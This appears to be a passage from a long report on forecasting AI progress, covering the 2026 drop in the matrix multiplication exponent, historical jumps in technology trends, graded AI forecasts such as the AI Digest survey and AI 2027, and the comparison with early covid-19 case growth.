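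In October the series dropped sharply. Pass (2026) records in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* that OpenAI reached 2.258 and then 9/4, or 2.25. The same month, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) refined the established method to reach 2.37115924, less than 0.00002 below the previous human record.

The old line was flat because the recent records all refined one approach, which began with an identity Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990. OpenAI's proof starts from polynomial multiplication. The school method for multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes *a*² multiplications of numbers, but 2*a* − 1 are enough, because the product's values at 2*a* − 1 points determine the product.

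A simplified version of the argument comes from Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. They give each polynomial multiplication a value that measures how much matrix multiplication it can perform. With a coefficients in each polynomial, the value is at least a^(4/3), which follows from rules for packing several small polynomial multiplications into a larger one. The value is also at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω), because the whole operation costs only 2a − 1 multiplications. Together these give

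a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω)

This can hold for arbitrarily large a only if 4/3 is no greater than 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

One of Doğan and colleagues' inequalities adds up the contributions of several calculations even when they share an input. Applying it to a construction that Volker Strassen published in 1987 gives an exponent below 2.3212 in a few lines, lower than every record from the Coppersmith–Winograd approach, including those of 2026. Mathematicians had the construction for almost 40 years and lacked only the inequality needed to get this result.

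The flat trend therefore showed how much people could still get out of one method. It did not show how close AI was to finding a better method or how far the exponent was from its true value, although a forecaster could easily have thought the exponent was approaching a limit near 2.37.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that the new approach's ingredients could not give an exponent below 9/4, however they were combined. On 24 November OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that no other method can either. As Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the proof uses networks that sort a list and compare neighbouring entries to find repeats. With an exponent below 9/4, many such networks could be compressed into one by more than another proven limit allows. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more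 surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2 than that the limit was 9/4. According to Mediafax, the computer-checked part of the proof covers methods that do not use division.

The November proof also contained a result that nobody was tracking and that OpenAI had not mentioned. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one of the proof's intermediate steps appears to answer a question about circuit size that had been open since the early 1970s.

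None of this makes computers faster. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October proof does not identify a matrix size at which the new method would be competitive. Pass later constructed an explicit algorithm, but its fixed overhead is so large that it has no practical use. A large jump in a measure and a large practical change can each happen without the other.

The matrix exponent doesn't show that flat series are generally about to break, because it attracts attention precisely for having broken. A chess program also differs from a theorem, since its developers have to confirm each gain by playing thousands of games, and one clever argument can't replace that work.

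### How often technologies have jumped off trend

AI Impacts, a research group, searched history for similar jumps. It measured each one by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was worth at least 100. It calls a jump robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

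The drop in the matrix exponent from 2.3712 to 2.25 is either very large or barely moderate, depending on which earlier trend it is compared with. It equals about 700 years of progress at the average rate from 2010 to 2024, but about 15 years at the average rate since 1969.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found moderate or large jumps in 20 of them, including large ones in 15. The jumps came from 63 events, but only ten of these produced a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists another five that produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years of progress. The researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped, so a random selection would probably contain fewer jumps.

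Some of the biggest jumps came when a completely different method replaced the old one. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sent messages by wire instead of by ship, and AI Impacts calculates that this jump equaled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. A second cable in 1866 added another 1,335 years. The exponent is a similar case, because the new proof replaced the old starting point instead of refining it.

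An important invention does not always produce a jump in the outcome people care about. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived. A death rate depends on how many patients receive a drug as well as how well it works. The record speed for passenger travel across the Atlantic had at least seven such jumps, because a single fast crossing can set a record.

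These figures suggest that any one measure rarely makes a large, clear jump in a given year. But forecasters follow many measures of AI at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the 38 trends cover an average of 100 years each. Ten large jumps would then be one for every 380 years of data, and someone following 200 measures could expect to see one about every two years, but would have little chance of guessing which measure would jump.

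## How earlier projections turned out

Forecasters have published dated, numerical forecasts about AI since at least 2021, and enough of the dates have passed to compare some of the predictions with what happened. A comparison is fair only if the forecaster fixed the question in advance. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that at the end of the year AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal could publish. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. When Cotra graded her forecasts that month on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she counted this one as beaten in spirit because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. A grader who took "write a paper" literally could say that the forecast still held.

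The question also needs a date, since almost any forecast of progress comes true eventually. An interval then shows how sure the forecaster was. If someone gives many 80% intervals, about four in five should contain the true value, and a much lower share means overconfidence. For yes-or-no questions, a grader can use the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster should score less.

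Anyone grading a forecast should compare it with a plain trend line drawn from the same data on the same day. Suppose a benchmark score is 40% and has been rising by 20 points a year. An expert predicts 65% for next year, and the result is 62%. The expert missed by 3 points and the trend line by 2, so the expert's judgement didn't improve the forecast. Few AI forecasters publish such a line beside their own number, so graders usually have to reconstruct it afterwards, when they already know which line would have done well.

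### An early miss on mathematics

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached about 50% in June 2022, three years early. On MMLU, the forecasters expected about 57% by mid-2022, but the best score was about 68%.

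A trend line would not have helped much with MATH, because the benchmark was only a few months old.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The AI Digest asked people to forecast where several indicators would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to analyse the 421 responses. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group already believed in fast progress.

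| Indicator | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
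| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. On RE-Bench, 1 is the score of a strong human solution.

When the intervals are pooled, 81% contained the outcome for the five benchmarks, almost exactly the intended share, and 65% did for revenue and public concern. But everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so the hundreds of intervals provide much less evidence than they would if each covered a different outcome. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66% after publishing its analysis, so the share for that row may be out of date.

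Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where respondents guessed too low. From the reasons they gave, Epoch AI thinks many argued that the test was hard instead of extending its trend. Others expected companies not to publish high hacking scores. Respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, reasoning that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they start rising and that companies were training models hard for this test. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%.

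OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. People overcorrected after this surprise: the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey overestimated by more, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%.

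The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure for OpenAI, which dated from August 2024. The three companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, which would still have been far too low.

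The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill with much confidence. The largest error was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where respondents doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts create such threats.

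People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later, and the difference between the groups was well within chance. A good one-year record of predicting these scores is therefore weak evidence about whose view of the 2030s is right.

Cotra came third, but she recounts on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. People are commonly thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness.

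### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published her forecasts for the year. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon on METR's tasks, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median forecast for the longest horizon METR would report by 31 December was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40 hours.

She started from the trend since 2019, in which horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. Extending it gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster, which implies a doubling time of nearly six months. Later that month METR published its new task suite, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. At that rate, Opus 4.5's horizon would reach about 40 hours by the end of the year.

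Cotra revised the forecast after about seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours. In early March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that 24 hours was much too conservative. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which requires a doubling time of about three and a half months starting from Opus 4.6.

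She also argued that growth might speed up on this scale because a month-long software project divides into parts more easily than a one-hour task does. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a large project while others carry out the pieces. The horizon, measured in one person's working time, would then grow very quickly even if the agents had improved only a little.

Nobody can grade the 24-hour forecast properly because METR's tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours, so there may be no reliable published figure to compare it with at the end of the year. The evidence that the forecast was too low is good but indirect, and it can't confirm the 100-hour guess.

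Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, made in the same month as the one that proved far too cautious, was roughly right. She predicted a rise from 154 to 169 over the year, almost exactly matching the existing growth of 15.5 points a year. In mid-August the AI Futures Project used 161 as the current score. A straight path to 169 would have reached about 163 by then, and the gap is within the index's error.

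Cotra also made predictions about ten specific tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of the first five by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. By 13 August AI had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had put at about 80%. No AI had organised a wedding, and Cotra was unsure whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, and she left much of the scoring to two AI models.

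### How fast reality followed AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed, quantitative story of AI development from 2025 onwards, in which AI automates its own research during 2027. They regarded 2027 as the single most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, measures how fast each indicator is moving as a percentage of its pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%.

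That average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace.

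The overall figure also depends on how the grader combines the indicators. Grouping them by category and averaging the categories gives 58% to 66%. Taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power. The project prefers the category average because computing power is an input and a less direct measure of what models can do.

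The prediction for METR's time horizon is itself in dispute. The horizon at 80% success was growing at 104% of the pace projected by a typical run of the team's 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

*Second Thoughts*, a blog, raised the more serious objection that AI's help to researchers, which causes the explosion in the story, was at only 17% of the predicted level. It argued that the 65% came mostly from indicators such as test scores and data-centre construction, which show little about what AI does in practice. The scenario's side replied that company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The objection still has force, because selling more AI does not show that AI is doing more of the research. However, the project attributes much of the shortfall to the story having overestimated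 how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

In August 2026 the project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as its working figure. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, since the graders dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow one for SWE-bench. They kept a survey question about public concern, the largest miss. Public concern does not determine how fast models improve, so it probably should not count towards a pace used to forecast capabilities.

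The choice matters because the project stretches the rest of the story by the same factor. AI would take over coding in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. The method also assumes that the remaining events will keep their order and relative spacing, which has already proved wrong for some of them. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as it does in the story, and the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals instead of three to nine.

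### The moving date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project also forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives the median forecast dates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
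| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December dates were later than the team's earlier ones. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quotes Kokotajlo explaining that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland had also moved his forecasts later after the team corrected errors in its model and after METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed programmers down.

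Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both dates earlier by about a year and a half. METR's new task suite showed a faster trend, and the latest models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle at 80% success from three years to one, a judgement about the goal that he based on how much Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on the trend.

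By August the team trusted the time horizon less, since nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to replace a company's engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one using company revenue and one using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, v is the uplift of an Automated Coder and d is the doubling time, the wait is

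d × log₂((v − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. If today's uplift is 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves to spring 2030. If it is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date is September 2027. Uncertainty about how much AI helps now can move the forecast by two and a half years.

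Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods in the full model gave similar dates, and became slightly more confident as a result. Their agreement gives only limited support for those dates, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The team acknowledges that it could have favoured its existing views without noticing.

The latest update followed METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR's best guesses were that Anthropic was moving at twice the old pace, and that without AI it would have moved at 1.2 times the old pace, which implies that AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

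All the team's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, because a company that reached it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

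The new dates depend heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, AI multiplied the pace by only about 1.2, and the November surprise largely disappears. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

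### Forecasts of the 2026 speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also appears to have underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. The fairest comparison is with AI's own contribution of about 1.7 times, since METR's twofold figure includes other causes such as hiring. Greenblatt's range would include the true value if METR's lower estimate is right.

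Greenblatt had already found an error in the same direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had expected time horizons on large software tasks that are easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The surprise was limited to easily checked work, since horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were only a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

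His scepticism about the most aggressive forecast has held up better. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research gave this around a 6% chance. In autumn 2026 people at Anthropic were still doing the most important parts of model training, so the company's date looks too early, although it has not quite passed.

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute about a larger speed-up. They asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight experts on AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%. Ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general questions, gave it 8%. When both groups were asked to assume that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters'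 was 18%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that level.

The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median chance of over 18%, compared with under 0.5% from the superforecasters. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold acceleration. The last two-year period that could count begins at the start of 2027, so nobody can yet grade the main question.

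### Benchmarks, real-world effects and trend lines

In these cases, forecasters erred in both directions on both benchmarks and real-world effects. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected, while public concern grew more slowly. AI's help with research was far behind *AI 2027*'s projection at the first grading but appeared to be ahead of it by November. Naam finds that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Forecasters should therefore project revenue, public opinion and usefulness separately rather than apply one discount to all real-world effects.

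The evidence that trend lines beat expert judgement is also mixed. Cotra's index forecast followed the index's trend and was on track in August, and respondents who ignored the Cybench trend did badly. But for the time horizon, Cotra's judgement was more accurate than extrapolating the trend since 2019, and extrapolating the trend since 2023 would probably have beaten both. For revenue, a trend line would have failed, as the experts did. The result depends on which trend line the grader picks, and none of these forecasters recorded one in advance to compare with their own forecast.

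Revisions can help show whether a forecaster is reacting too slowly. If a median date already reflected everything the forecaster knew, the next revision would be about as likely to move it later as earlier. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026. That could easily be chance, since three revisions would all go in the same direction about a quarter of the time anyway, but a fourth and fifth move in the same direction would be harder to attribute to chance.

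Almost no AI projections reaching more than two years ahead can be graded. Steinhardt's forecasters expected one benchmark result three years later than it came. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a story about the years up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes most of it as a garbled but basically reasonable history. However, the reviewer co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, and readers can easily find matches in a story that doesn't answer fixed questions. The story gave AI propaganda a large role, and a member of the *AI 2027* team has since acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than feared. Two cases are too few to establish how accurate five-year AI projections usually are, or whether trend lines would do better than people over that span.

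## What the comparison with early 2020 supports

Few long-range AI forecasts are old enough to grade, so people who expect rapid change often point to a forecast about covid-19. In early 2020, the disease was still rare outside China, but cases were doubling every few days. Some people extended the trend and concluded that a pandemic was coming, while many politicians and commentators looked at the small totals and saw little cause for alarm. Several AI researchers, executives and writers argue that the world is now making the same mistake about AI.

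### The argument and the people who make it

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made the comparison in a September 2025 blog post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He complained that people noticed the models' mistakes and concluded that AI would never do the work as well as a person. He extended the trend in METR's time horizons and predicted that models would be able to work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, this came true in February 2026 at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%.

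Matt Shumer's essay *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) brought the idea to a much larger audience. It had 65 million views within days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that sells an AI writing tool. He thinks the public is where it was in early 2020, when the warnings seemed overblown. His main evidence is from his own job, where he says he describes an app to an AI model, leaves for four hours and comes back to a finished product. He expects law, finance, medicine and other office work to follow, and advises readers to practise with the best models for an hour a day and build up savings.

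Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a similar story in April 2026 (*Event Replay*, OpenAI). In early 2020 his staff checked the case counts every day and planned to work from home, and an article made fun of them. One cold night he walked for hours through San Francisco in a mask, past full bars and restaurants, expecting a lockdown. He said he had not felt that way as strongly since, until now, with AI models that society has not yet absorbed.

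The philosopher Will MacAskill gave a more careful version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He contrasts two ways of forecasting. One assumes that broad patterns, such as the steady pace of technological change over the past century, will continue. The other identifies the underlying process and extrapolates from that, even if it means the broad pattern breaks. In early 2020 that process was the spread of infection. MacAskill thinks the second method has done better on covid, vaccines, solar power and AI, but he says that he tracked the results only informally and that superforecasters do not share many of his views on AI.

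Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. People underestimate exponential growth.
2. AI capabilities are growing exponentially, and will do so for long enough to transform society.
3. People close to AI have seen this before everyone else.
4. Institutions take so long to prepare that they must start before the change is obvious.

The conclusion is that governments, companies and individuals should prepare now for something much bigger than AI's present effects.

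The pandemic is evidence about how people and institutions behave, but only evidence about AI can show whether its capabilities will keep growing exponentially. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog post that sets out MacAskill's comparison, concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for covid. But it argues that nobody has a very strong case for a plateau either, so the chance of very rapid growth is too large to ignore. That is a good reason to prepare, but it is a weaker claim than Shumer's statement that he knows the next two to five years will be disorienting.

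### How badly people misjudge exponential growth

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, conservatives more than liberals.

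In the second study, participants who first read a three-sentence warning about this mistake made guesses that curved upwards more. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. That was five doublings, so the correct answer was 32 times the current number. Participants who worked up to the answer in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one go.

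Both methods also increased support for social distancing, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the estimates. If the methods had no effect, chance alone would produce differences this large about 2% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% for the stepwise estimates.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) tested 227 students of law, medicine, architecture and other subjects at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020. The students imagined a country with 974 infections and estimated the total after 30 days. Half received a daily growth rate, and the other half received the equivalent doubling time.

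| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rate | Median answer, given doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast spread (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections avoided by slowing the fast spread to the slow one | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020), 90% of the students who received a growth rate answered too low when the spread was fast, as did 67% of those who received a doubling time. Even more of them underestimated the benefit of slowing the spread. More than four in five in each group expected the other students to answer too low, so knowing about the bias did not prevent it. But the median participant judged the benefit correctly when it was described as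 time gained. Slowing the outbreak delays the millionth case from day 30 to about day 80.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends estimating doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. For growth of 26% a day, this gives 2.8 days. The rule fails at the yearly rates common in AI. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 228% a year, but the rule would give a doubling time of less than four months.

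The bias should distort long AI forecasts more than short ones. In the slow outbreak, cases doubled fewer than four times, and the students who were given the doubling time did reasonably well. A time horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year, but takes more than three years to reach the ten doublings of the fast outbreak. One-year forecasts show signs of the bias too. For example, respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated AI companies' revenue.

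The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *Empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes people's repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". That may explain some of them, but Schonger and Sele told their participants how fast infections were growing and that they would keep growing at that rate. Someone who expects AI progress to slow down may be wrong, but they are questioning whether the growth rate will hold and have not necessarily miscalculated what it would lead to.

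### Did insiders see it first?

OpenAI's staff were not epidemiologists in 2020, and Altman credits their early alarm to their experience with exponential growth. They were reading case counts that anyone could check. Their success is a reason to take a public trend seriously when the authorities sound relaxed, but a much weaker reason to trust people who have private information and a commercial interest in the outcome.

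Insiders had a mixed record in early 2020. Shefrin (2020), in *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, recounts that the US national security adviser warned President Trump on 28 January 2020 that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. In early April, Anthony Fauci, perhaps the most respected member of the White House task force, said US deaths might not exceed 60,000, but they passed 200,000 in September.

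People also remember warnings that came true better than false alarms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem in a June 2024 talk, Manifold Markets' *What will March 2020 for AI look like?* A government that took every early warning seriously would have recognized the covid threat in January, but it would also have acted on warnings from many cranks. A fair test of insiders would count their false alarms too, and MacAskill's informal score is not such a test.

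Pavón objects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal. That was a fair criticism in February 2026. METR's November assessment of Anthropic has since provided better evidence for fast progress, but much of the data behind it is secret. Outsiders can't check the most important AI numbers the way Altman's staff could check case counts.

Working in AI doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Anthropic's date for "powerful AI" looks too early, while Cotra and Greenblatt underestimated progress in 2026.

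### What the early case counts could predict

In mid-February 2020 the United States had 15 known cases, and Trump said the number would soon be close to zero. By the end of the month there were 66. Suppose a forecaster had used only those two counts to predict the total for the end of March.

| Method | Forecast for 31 March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | About 180 |
| Exponential, doubling every 6.5 days as in late February | About 1,750 |
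| Exponential, doubling every 3 days as in March | About 85,000 |
| Actual count | 164,620 |

The exponential forecast from the February counts was much better than the straight line, but still too low by a factor of more than 90. This was partly because the country tested so few people in February that it missed most infections. The early counts showed that the outbreak was growing but were a very poor guide to its size.

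The delta variant's arrival in Britain followed a similar pattern. In Yates's figures, the weekly multiplier fell from nine to two within a month, so nobody could have calculated the later numbers from the first two. But a forecaster who expected continued growth would have been right every week.

Petropoulos and Makridakis published *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (2020) while the first wave was still growing. They extended the series of confirmed cases and forecast a continuing increase, with wide uncertainty. They also pointed out that underestimating a pandemic is worse than overestimating one.

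#### The forecast of 60,000 deaths

Forecasters did much worse when they tried to predict where the growth would end. On 15 April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, projected that covid would eventually kill 60,308 Americans. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* notes that deaths passed that figure before the end of April and exceeded 125,000 by 1 July. On 4 May, as states reopened, IHME raised its projection to 134,475.

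*Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains what went wrong. Most early models simulated how the virus passes from person to person. They tended to assume that people would carry on as normal, and so projected millions of deaths in the United States and Europe. IHME wanted to include the effect of social distancing, so it fitted a curve to recorded deaths instead:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

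D is the total number of deaths by day t, p is the final total, β is the day on which daily deaths peak, and α controls how fast they rise. The function erf is S-shaped and symmetrical, so in this formula daily deaths fall exactly as fast as they rose, and half of all deaths come before the peak. On 15 April the United States had recorded 26,922 deaths, and IHME believed the peak had just passed. Doubling that gives about 54,000, not far from IHME's projection.

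IHME had one completed outbreak to learn from, in Wuhan, where the curve was roughly symmetrical. In many other places deaths stayed near their peak and then fell slowly. On 27 March IHME projected that New York would have at most 26,444 deaths, but by 22 June it had 31,125. Even IHME's next-day forecasts were overconfident, with the true number falling outside the 95% interval 70% of the time. An update on 17 April allowed for a slower decline, and the forecasts improved.

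Anyone who fits a ceiling to AI's progress is in a worse position, because there is no completed case to work from. The ceiling in Ge and colleagues' logistic curve failed in much the same way as IHME's projection of 60,000 deaths. Shefrin writes that IHME's low projection also had a political effect, because it supported people who wanted to reopen the economy quickly.

#### Millions of short-range forecasts

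More data and practice did not solve the problem. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, which predicted weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts were generally worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, delta and omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% prediction intervals contained the true number. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming case numbers would not change, and a third did worse than a simple linear trend.

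Some of the uncertainty comes from chance. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, studied simulated outbreaks that were certain to die out, and assumed that the forecaster knew the infection and recovery rates perfectly. The typical variation in an outbreak's final size was still larger than its average size unless the recovery rate was at least 2.4 times the infection rate.

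People also respond to forecasts. *Mathematical models for COVID-19 pandemic* points out that a dire prediction can frighten people into staying at home, which makes the prediction wrong. In AI, a forecast of rapid progress could instead help bring that progress about by attracting investment.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Scientists understood how viruses spread before covid existed. Each infected person infects others, so new infections rise in proportion to current ones, and growth is exponential until people become immune or change their behaviour. AI progress has instead depended largely on companies choosing to spend more on training each year. AI now helps more with research, which makes the comparison closer than it was when Schrittwieser wrote. But nobody has established that this help is enough to sustain acceleration, whereas the feedback in an epidemic begins with the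 first few cases.

Patel's main objection is that AI capability curves don't track real-world effects as directly as infection curves do. In a pandemic, infections grow exponentially and are themselves the harm, or close to it. Ten times as many infections in the same population lead to roughly ten times as many deaths. A tenfold increase in METR's time horizon has no comparably fixed effect on jobs, science or safety. Case counts were also imperfect, and in June 2020 the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that there were ten more infections for every reported case. But people agreed on what the true number of infections would mean, and there is no such agreement about a score on the ECI.

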